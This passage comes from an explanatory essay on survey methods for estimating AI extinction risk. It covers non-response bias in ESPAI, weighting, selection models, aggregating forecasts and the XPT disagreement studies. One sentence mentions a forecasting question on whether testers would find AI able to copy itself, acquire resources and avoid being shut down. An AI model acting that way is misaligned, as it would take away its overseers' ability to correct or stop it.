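| Assumed share of non-respondents who are concerned | Bounds on the true share |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 5.7% to 90.7% |
| 10% to 60% | 14% to 57% |
| 20% to 45% | 23% to 44% |

Paul Christiano made an assumption of this type when he guessed that the response ratio is at most about 1.5 in either direction. Applied to the survey's 38%, it gives a range of 29% to 48%. The survey can't show whether any of these limits is right.

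A Norwegian survey provides a rare check on bounds and other corrections against the truth. In April 2020, Statistics Norway asked a random sample of adults about their work before and after the first COVID-19 lockdown, and 47% of those invited online completed the survey. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) linked the sample to government records of earnings and employment for everyone invited. They then tried to estimate the population's figures from the participants' records alone. The worst-case bounds put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%. The true figure was 57%, so the bounds were correct but too wide to be much use.

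### Going back to some of the people who didn't answer

Organisers can follow up a small random sample of non-respondents to replace assumptions about them with data. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz introduced this method in 1946, and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, used it in 2004. After the first phase, organisers choose some of the non-respondents and make a more intensive, sometimes more personal, effort to reach them (Smith, 2006, *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*). The extra effort is feasible because they concentrate on a few people.

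The follow-up result replaces the unknown share in the formula. If ESPAI's organisers had followed up 400 non-respondents, all of them had answered, and 25% were concerned, the estimate would be 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 25%, or 27%, with a margin of error of about four points. The 400 answers would have far more weight in the estimate than the original 2,778 because they would represent 85% of the researchers.

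In practice, some of the 400 would ignore the follow-up too. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) applies worst-case bounds only to the people who are still missing. If 60% of the 400 answered and 25% of those were concerned, the true share would lie between 18% and 52%. That range is still wide, but less than half as wide as the original. In a survey experiment with 1,980 participants, 536 hadn't reported an outcome, and following up with just 100 of them narrowed the bounds by a factor of 3.6.

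A shorter questionnaire may help. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* describes sending non-respondents only a few key questions. ESPAI's organisers could ask for one probability instead of sending the 16-minute survey, but a single question about extinction would reveal the topic they had tried to keep vague. Researchers might also answer the question differently if it came alone than if it came at the end of a long survey. To measure that effect, the organisers could also give the short version to a random part of the original sample.

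Higher pay is the other obvious way to raise the response rate. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. In the forum discussion of ESPAI, the commenter lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying $100 each. If 30% answered, the 1,200 payments would total $120,000, compared with about $139,000 if all of ESPAI's respondents claimed their $50. A sample of 1,200 is large enough for most purposes. Raising the response rate from 15% to 30% would, by Meng's identity, reduce the bias by about a third if the correlation between concern and responding stayed the same. But Katja Grace replied that the organisers had already tried $100, and that if anything it had lowered the response rate. The commenter found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant.

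Paying people more to take part can also make a sample less representative. Statistics Norway randomly offered some people a chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Among those with a 7% or 10% chance of winning, 52% took part, compared with 46% of those offered nothing, but the extra participants made the survey less accurate. Dutz and colleagues found that participants offered nothing had earned 18% more than the population before the lockdown, while participants in the groups with the best odds had earned 30% more.

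They suggest that some non-participants saw the invitation but thought the reward too small, while others never saw it. A larger reward could persuade only the first group. If many AI researchers delete or miss emails from strangers, a phone call or a conversation at a conference may reach more of them than adding $50 to the reward.

### Weighting, raking and regression

Organisers who can't afford a follow-up usually assume that respondents can stand in for non-respondents of the same kind. The simplest way is to divide people into groups, such as industry and academia, and to average the groups' results in the proportions found in the population:

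estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × result among its respondents)

With many traits, some groups have too few respondents for this to work, or nobody knows how large they are in the population. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population by sector, then adjusts them again to match it by region. The second adjustment slightly changes the sector proportions, so the analyst repeats both steps until all the totals fit.

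Multilevel regression with poststratification uses a statistical model to predict opinion from people's traits. For a small group, such as women in industry in Asia, the model combines the few answers available with answers from similar groups. The analyst then averages the predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

Since industry and academia had the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, no weighting of ESPAI by sector could change it.

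Region could make a little more difference, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates. Data from Grace and colleagues allow a rough correction. On the question about machines surpassing humans, about 39% of respondents with a reported region had studied in Asia. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. If the people who live in Asia and those who studied there are largely the same, the Asia-educated share should be about 46%. If 55% of that group and 42% of everyone else put the risk at 10% or more, the correction would raise the overall share from 47% to 48%, and the median would still be 5%.

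Forecast dates would hardly change either. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others, so raising their weight by seven percentage points would make the average date less than a year earlier.

None of this removes selection on concern itself. If 25% of researchers in both industry and academia were concerned, and concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, the survey would find 40% in each sector, and any weighting of the sectors would still give 40%. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, explains that weighting and multilevel regression both assume that respondents don't differ in their opinions from nonrespondents with the same measured traits. To weight by concern, the organisers would have to know how many researchers are concerned,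 which is what they ran the survey to find out.

A public sign of concern could be a partial substitute. ESPAI's organisers could look up which invited authors had published on AI safety or signed a statement about extinction, and weight the responses accordingly. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly weighted its LEAP panel by ties to effective altruism. But a researcher who worries about AI and hasn't published or signed anything would still be grouped with one who thinks such worries are absurd.

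Weighting worked badly in a Norwegian survey about jobs, even though the analysts had good data. Dutz and colleagues found that weighting by characteristics of people's home districts, such as unemployment and income, barely changed the errors. Weighting by each person's age, sex, schooling and immigration status changed them more, but often made them worse. Among the best-paid participants, the overestimate of job losses grew from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Adjusting with machine learning also left large errors. Bias may behave differently in a survey about AI, but this result is a reason not to assume that weighting makes an estimate more accurate.

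### Late answers as a guide to missing ones

People who answer a survey only after several reminders may resemble those who never answer, since they would have been non-respondents if the organisers had given up sooner. An analyst can therefore compare early answers with late ones and extrapolate any difference to the non-respondents. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) presents a method of this kind that requires less data than most alternatives.

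ESPAI would suit a comparison of early and late answers. The organisers invited most researchers on 15 October 2023, sent reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and closed the survey on the 24th. They don't seem to have published the two groups' answers separately.

Late answers can suggest the direction of the bias, but its size is hard to estimate because we don't know how far the trend from early to late respondents continues among those who never answered. Suppose three waves of respondents each made up 5% of the researchers invited, and that 42% of the first wave were concerned, 38% of the second and 34% of the third. If all the non-respondents resemble the third wave, the true share is 35%. If concern keeps falling by four points with every further 5% of researchers until it reaches zero, the true share is 12%.

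Whether adjusting for late participants moves an estimate in the right direction may depend on why they were late. In a Norwegian survey, people who took part after a major reminder had lower earnings and employment than those who took part before it. The survey had overestimated both, so treating these late participants as typical of non-participants would have moved the estimates in the right direction. But people attracted by a reward had, if anything, higher earnings and employment than the other participants, so treating them as typical of the remaining non-participants would have made the error worse.

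### Selection models and random payments

Selection models describe together whether people respond and what they think. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. In a general form, each person has a reluctance u, from 0 for the most willing to 1 for the least willing, and takes part if u is below the response rate. Let m(u) be the share of people with reluctance u who are concerned. ESPAI shows the average of m(u) for u from 0 to 0.15, while the true share of concerned people is the average from 0 to 1.

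A survey with a single response rate gives only one average, which can't show whether people who are more reluctant to respond are more or less concerned about AI. In Bailey's example, a poll finds 40% approval of a politician. True approval could be 60% if supporters avoid pollsters, or 20% if they are especially keen to respond.

A random payment provides a second response rate. Because chance decides who gets the offer, the paid and unpaid groups have the same opinions on average before anyone responds. If the respondents' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, and the money hasn't changed anyone's answer, opinion must be related to responding. Assuming that payment never puts anyone off, the share of concerned people among those whom it persuaded is

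(r₁ × s₁ − r₀ × s₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and s₁ are the response rate and the concerned share in the paid group, and r₀ and s₀ are the same figures in the unpaid group.

Grace and colleagues came close to running this experiment with ESPAI. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the email addresses (about 1,000) and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group, which ended the experiment. The pilot invitations went out on 11 October, and an analyst could use only the answers that arrived before the unpaid group heard about the money. Those answers come from people who respond quickly, who may not be typical even of respondents.

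Even if the organisers had kept the groups separate to the end, they would have learned little from groups that small. Suppose that 8% of the unpaid group had responded and 42% of those respondents were concerned, while 15% of the paid group had responded and 38% of those respondents were concerned. The formula then gives 33% as the share concerned among people who responded only because they were paid, with a margin of error of about 22 points. Dividing all 18,459 researchers equally between the two conditions would have reduced the margin to about seven points.

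Estimating the true share would also have required an assumption about the 85% who didn't respond even for $50. Here are three assumptions that fit the invented figures equally well:

| Assumption | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| Non-respondents have the same views as the people persuaded by $50 | 34% |
| Concern multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor, with or without pay | 15% |
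| Concern falls in a straight line as reluctance rises | −11% |

A share can't be negative, and stopping the line at zero would give an estimate of about 9%. The data don't show whether 9%, 15% or 34% is the best estimate, because they contain no information about people who are hard to persuade.

Bailey assumes that opinion multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor with and without the incentive, and warns that the method fails if the incentive works differently on people with different opinions. For example, an incentive that attracted only supporters of Joe Biden could make the model's estimate of his support higher than the survey's. ESPAI may well violate this assumption. If some researchers respond because AI risk interests them and others for the money, payment will mostly attract the second group. The invented figures would also fit a true share of 30% if concern multiplied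 the odds of responding by 1.8 without pay and by 1.5 with it. The model's estimate would then be 15%, half the true share.

Selection models also did badly in the Norwegian test. Dutz and colleagues found that a Heckman model put employment before the lockdown at 83% and a straight-line model at 77%, when the true rate was 57%. The people attracted by the reward were more likely to have jobs than the other participants, so both models produced an even higher employment rate for the people who still didn't take part. But many of those people probably hadn't seen the invitation, and they were less likely to have jobs.

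Dutz and colleagues then built a model that separates people who decline an invitation from people who miss it, using rewards to learn about the first group and reminders to learn about the second. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those of the older models. But the team designed it after seeing how those models had failed on the same data, so success on a different survey would be more convincing.

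Random payments detect bias more reliably than they remove it. In Norway, 7.5% of the unpaid participants said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of the best-paid ones. Researchers could see this sign of bias without government records. Opinions can differ in the same way. In a 2011 Swiss election survey, the people attracted by random payments held more nationalist views than those who took part without them, and weighting didn't account for the difference. ESPAI's organisers could test for bias in any future round by randomly assigning several levels of pay and keeping them until the survey closes.

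### Adjusting for who speaks in public

A list of p(doom) values has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people could have been on it. Someone who wanted to correct for that would have to build the missing survey around the public statements:

1. Define who could have spoken, for instance everyone who published at ESPAI's six venues in a given year and all research staff at certain companies.
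2. Search interviews, articles, social media and open letters to find out which of them have spoken publicly about the risk.
3. Draw one random sample from those who have spoken and another from those who haven't, and ask both for their estimates in confidence.
4. Compare the two sets of answers, then combine them in proportion to each group's share of the list.

If 200 of 10,000 eligible people have spoken publicly, and in a private survey 60% of those 200 and 30% of the others put the risk at 10% or more, the true share across the whole group is about 31%. The survey would also show how strongly concern affects the decision to speak. About 3.9% of those who put the risk at 10% or more have spoken (120 of 3,060), compared with 1.2% of the rest (80 of 6,940), so they are 3.4 times as likely to have spoken. An analyst could use that ratio to adjust other collections of public statements from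 the same field. Comparing the full range of estimates would be better than dividing people at 10%, which groups confident sceptics, who may also be unusually keen to speak, with everyone else below the cutoff.

The private answers would also let researchers run the missing test for hype by comparing what the same people say in public and in confidence. If their public and private answers match but few colleagues share their estimates, the problem is who chose to speak. Researchers could find where the selection happens by asking the colleagues who didn't speak publicly whether they had ever turned down an interview or whether their employer had stopped them from giving one.

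Employees may not trust a promise of confidentiality. One remedy is to have each person toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then reveals little about any individual, but the organisers can still estimate the total. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. The margin of error is about twice as large as it would be if everyone answered the question directly.

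The method works for thousands of researchers but not for the heads of the leading companies, who are too few to stay anonymous. The people sampled can also decline to answer, which brings back self-selection on a smaller scale. Defending a figure in public may make someone more attached to it, so the comparison would show how speakers differ from their colleagues now, but not how they differed before they spoke.

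### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Another approach is to ask each respondent two questions: what they think, and how they expect others to answer. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a way of scoring the answers that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents earn points for predicting the others accurately, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part of the score is

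log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that belief to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and has the best chance of a high score by stating it honestly. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group whose members would interpret the same evidence in the same way, honesty is the best strategy as long as everyone else is honest. This could discourage researchers from exaggerating or playing down their estimates, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

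Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to look for the correct answer by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If you ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most may say yes because it is the state's best-known city, and they will expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg will say no, but they will also expect most others to say yes. "No" is then more common than predicted, so the "surprisingly popular" method selects it even though most people said yes.

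Neither technique corrects for who took part. Suppose 38% of survey respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but respondents predict on average that only 25% of AI researchers will. The high estimate is surprisingly popular, which might mean that the 38% know something their colleagues don't. But self-selection alone could equally explain the gap, if 25% is right for the whole field and concerned researchers were more likely to respond.

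The method can be checked on state capitals because anyone can look up the answer, but nobody can look up whether AI will cause extinction. It also isn't clear that any group of researchers has relevant knowledge that the others lack, as people who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital do. A minority may give higher estimates than its colleagues expect because it understands the danger better, or because its members read the same forum.

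Predictions about colleagues could still help with non-response if organisers treated them as reports on people the survey didn't reach. In a similar question about timing, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would surpass humans, and 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. A future survey could ask each respondent how many of the last five colleagues they talked to about AI would put the risk at 10% or more. This would systematically gather the kind of evidence lilly got from two professors. If 38% of respondents were concerned but they reported that only 20% of their colleagues were, the organisers would have a reason to suspect selection. They couldn't simply use the 20% instead, because people often misjudge what their colleagues think, and worried researchers may mostly know other worried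 researchers.

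## Does disagreement between people measure uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about AI risk, so their estimates would still vary widely after a perfect correction for self-selection. The width of that range is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the risk is, because everyone on a panel can give the same estimate while being very unsure of it, and people can also disagree when each of them is confident.

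### Two panels with the same average

Suppose everyone on one panel puts the risk of a disaster at 10%, while on another panel half the members say 1% and half say 19%. The average is 10% on both. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when someone is sure either way. If p̄ is a panel's average, its total variance splits exactly into two parts:

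p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between members

The first part is the members' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. For the agreed panel, 0.09 = 0.09 + 0, and for the split panel, 0.09 = 0.0819 + 0.0081. Disagreement makes up only 9% of the split panel's uncertainty. The rest would remain, on average, even if we knew which half to believe, because even the people who say 19% don't know whether the disaster will happen.

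Economists use the same split for inflation forecasts. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, applies it to a European Central Bank survey in which forecasters give probabilities for a range of inflation rates. The forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 73% of total uncertainty, and disagreement between them accounts for the rest. The two parts don't always move together. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when inflation is below target, forecasters disagree more while each stays as confident as before. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), forecasters whose information is out of date all fall back on the long-run average, so they agree more even though each has become less certain. A narrow range of answers about AI could likewise mean that nobody has learned much.

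The two panels also differ in how much further research could be worth. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a $5 billion precaution would prevent it. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth buying on either panel's advice. But suppose one half of the split panel is right, with even chances for each, and a study could show which. If the risk turned out to be 1%, it would be better to skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. If it turned out to be 19%, the precaution would still be worth its $5 billion cost. The study would lower the average cost from $5 billion to $3 billion, so it is worth up to $2 billion.

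When all the members of a panel give the same estimate, their agreement doesn't show whether further research could change it. Every member might say 10% because each sees an even chance that further research would point to 1% or to 19%. Organisers could check for this by asking members how far they expect their own estimates to move in the next few years.

### Why the range of answers isn't a confidence interval

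A survey's 95% confidence interval is usually for the average opinion of a population. The method used to calculate it would capture that average in 95% of repeated random samples. The interval narrows as more people respond, but the range of answers doesn't. If half of all researchers say 1% and half say 19%, the answers will range from 1% to 19% whether the survey includes 100 researchers or 10,000. Neither the range nor the interval has to contain the actual risk. If everyone relied on the same mistaken argument, their answers could be close together and all far from the truth.

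Averaging many answers cancels out errors only to the extent that people make different ones. If n people's errors are equally large and every pair of errors has a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the XPT's 29 AI experts would count as 4.4 independent people and ESPAI's 2,778 respondents as 5.0. No number of respondents could count as more than five. This problem is separate from the one Meng's identity describes, and it would remain if every researcher answered. Nobody can calculate c for AI risk without knowing the right answer, but it is unlikely to be zero. Researchers read many of the same papers, and the XPT gave its participants background material that included earlier experts' estimates.

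The same answers can imply different probabilities, depending on what people believed beforehand and how much their evidence overlaps. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post about combining forecasts, gives an example in which two experts both say 25%. If they both started at 10% and then found independent evidence, each piece of evidence tripled the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. Together, the two pieces raise the odds to 1:1, so the combined estimate should be 50%. If they had both started at 50% and found independent evidence, the combined estimate should be 10%. If they had read the same evidence, the second expert's answer would add nothing, and the best estimate would still be 25%. Surveys seldom ask what people believed before they saw the evidence, or which evidence they saw, so analysts usually average the answers.

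### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

One alternative to the ordinary mean is the geometric mean of odds. For the split panel, we multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by the odds of 19 to 81 and take the square root. The result is odds of about 0.049, or a probability of about 4.6%, less than half the mean of 10%. The median is also 10% if we follow the usual convention and take the midpoint between the two middle answers, but it would change to 1% or 19% if one member switched to the other answer.

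*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. The mean is the right choice if one expert's estimate is sound, the others add no information and we don't know which is the sound one. It also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean for each event is one-third, so the total is 100%, but the geometric method gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A single absurdly low answer also can't lower the mean very much. Finally, expected losses are proportional to probability, so a chance that the expert who says 10% is right should matter more to a decision than whether another expert says 0.01% or 0.00001%.

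One reason to use the geometric mean of odds is that a very low estimate may reflect real knowledge. If one person says 10% and a better-informed person lowers their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the ordinary mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The geometric mean also fits better with how people should respond to evidence. If the split panel learns something that doubles everyone's odds of disaster, the geometric mean is the same whether we combine the estimates before or after the members update. The ordinary mean is 18.2% if we combine them before the update and 17.0% if we combine them after.

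Extremely high or low answers have little effect on the median. A commenter on the post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. That one answer raises the mean to about 1 in 100, while the median is still 1 in 100 million. But an outlier has just as little effect on the median when it is right. In another commenter's example, nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence within a year, and say 1 in 100 million because the sequence is so long. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

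The numbers in the two examples are the same, so no formula can distinguish them. Sceptics about AI risk may think the debate resembles the lottery, while people who have spent years studying the risk may think they are like the person who looked up the sequence. An analyst who chooses an average takes a position on which example fits the debate, even if they don't intend to.

### How far apart the tournament's forecasts were

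The XPT received 163 forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, of which seven were exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001% and the 95th about 37%, almost 400,000 times as high. For extinction by nuclear war, the equivalent ratio was under 6,000.

These percentiles come from one of two forum analyses of the data. That analysis converted each forecast into a constant annual risk and then compared several averages. The last column of the table shows the averages converted back into a risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

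| Average, excluding zeros | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 9% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The choice of average changes the result about 22-fold, more than the eightfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. The analyst left the zeros out of every average because they seemed nonsensical, and including even one would make the geometric mean zero. Only 4% of participants gave the seven zeros, but counting them as one in a quadrillion lowers the geometric mean from about 0.4% to about 0.1%, while the mean and the median hardly change.

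The second analysis covered each group separately. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Apart from two very low outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed most, but even their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates differed by a factor of about 10 billion. Estimates varied far more within groups than the medians did between groups, so the choice of whom to invite explains only part of the spread.

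Ratios can exaggerate how much people disagree in practice. Estimates of one in a billion and one in a million differ by a factor of 1,000, but the people who give them would probably support much the same policies. The experiments on wording also suggest that few people can tell such probabilities apart. Estimates of 1% and 37% differ by a factor of only 37, but that difference matters far more to a government.

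### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 follow-up to the XPT to explain the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk, with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants were asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, and disempowerment alone didn't count.

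Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated on a forum and had regular video calls with someone from the other side. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

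The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about the wider field. The fact that the gap hardly closed is more informative, and Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for it.

The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding, which explaining the arguments should have reduced. When participants listed the best arguments for each side, their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

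The two sides might have disagreed about the long-term risk because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that could change people's minds, and the organisers collected forecasts on the most promising. The most useful question was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the testers found no such ability. Finding it would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

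The two groups' long-term forecasts were closer than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed more about when it would come, with the sceptics giving a 7.6% chance that it would happen before 2100 and the concerned group 35%. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the median sceptic thought it far more likely than the median concerned participant did that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely.

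One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups saw the world differently. The sceptics expected change to be slow, distrusted long theoretical arguments, and thought many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right to prevent it, and pointed to the species that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues drew this explanation from participants' comments and didn't test it. A commenter suggested that the difference might not extend to other topics, since people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, whatever their usual habits.

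*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, not in their morals. So evidence could eventually settle the disagreement.

The project also showed how unstable a single person's estimates can be. The organisers asked what the risk would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants gave a median of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a more detailed version. Their usual estimate was 25%, so they took the deaths as grounds for more alarm in the short exercise but less in the long one, perhaps because the deaths would have warned the world.

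### When rational people can't agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes lasting disagreement look odd. If two people start with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior) and update them correctly on the evidence each sees, their estimates for an event must be equal whenever those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

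A rational person's estimate is itself evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 10% and look at independent evidence. Anna's evidence triples her odds, raising her estimate to 25%, while Ben's multiplies his odds by 3/8, lowering his estimate to 4%. When they compare estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was without seeing it. Each then multiplies their own odds by the other's factor, and both arrive at 11%.

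The participants in the XPT and its follow-up knew one another's estimates fairly well, so at least one of the theorem's other conditions probably failed. They may not have had a common prior. If Anna had started at 10% and Ben at 0.1%, they could share all their evidence, agree on how strong it was and still give odds that differed by a factor of about 110. Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups started from different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence.

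Trust was also low, and Anna's calculation works only if she believes that Ben handled his evidence properly. Each side treated its own experts' opinions as evidence and largely discounted the other's. The concerned participants said they would be much less worried if leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

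People may also fail to update as the theorem requires. Karger and colleagues write that the XPT's lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence like ideal reasoners. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This is consistent with that explanation, but also with an honest belief that the danger is several decades away.

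Persistent disagreement shows that people start from different assumptions, distrust each other or reason imperfectly, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken. One commenter thought it was mainly evidence against the concerned group's view, because an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably weak. This reasoning would be more convincing if those records covered questions like AI risk.

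Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, argues that people will never agree on their priors, but that science can establish facts so firmly that the priors stop mattering. To raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. The same evidence would raise a concerned person's estimate from 20% to 98%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of about 200, but both would consider the situation an emergency.

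### A middling probability or no probability?

Some people conclude from this disagreement that the sensible estimate is somewhere in the middle, and there is a good argument for part of that view. Someone who gives the concerned group a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise believes the sceptics, should put the risk at about 2.1% (a tenth of 20% plus nine-tenths of 0.12%). To stay below 1%, they would have to be more than 95% confident in the sceptics, and few outsiders have grounds for that much confidence.

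Disagreement doesn't by itself justify a particular figure. If everyone in the follow-up project had given their group's final median, the mean would have been 10%. With 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, it would have been 1.9%. The mean depends on whom the organisers invite, so pooling estimates doesn't remove selection bias. A pooled estimate may also combine forecasts of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the LEAP experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The average of the two, 13.5%, doesn't refer to any single event or time period.

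Others conclude that the numbers contain hardly any information. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that anyone who finds the question too complicated can "just make up a number". Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the danger, but she was more sympathetic to their essay than most people who are as worried as she is. Her reason was that scientific standards of evidence help people with different biases reach agreement.

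The XPT data support this view of exact figures, because an average that can be 0.4% or 9% depending on the formula isn't a measurement. But the answers aren't random. In the follow-up, both groups thought AI was more likely to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years (1% and 32%) than to cause an existential catastrophe, as they should, and they could say what would change their minds. A government that rejects every estimate still has to choose, since doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing useful can be done.

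How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of acting. In the example of the $100 billion disaster, a precaution is worth buying at either 1% or 19% if it costs less than $1 billion, and at neither if it costs more than $19 billion. It matters which half of the panel is right only if the cost falls between those amounts. Several sceptics in the follow-up project thought that even their own estimates justified action, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They and the concerned group could probably agree on cheap measures such as testing models for dangerous abilities, but a long halt to AI development would cost so much that the decision might depend on whose estimate was closer.

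## Have past forecasts about AI been accurate enough to say whom to trust?

An outsider who can't judge the arguments about AI risk could side with whoever has the better forecasting record. Some careful forecasts about AI have now come true or failed, so it is possible to start comparing forecasters' records.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen (0.1²) and 0.81 if it does (0.9²). Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

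The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% and says so has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Their expected score would be 0.10 if they said 0% to sound confident, and 0.13 if they said 30% to sound alarmed. If the gap weren't squared, the same person would expect to score 0.18 by saying 10% and only 0.10 by saying 0%, so they would have a reason to say 0%.

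Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters in earlier tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 on a different set of questions. The lower score could reflect easier questions rather than better forecasting.

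### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on topics including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain.

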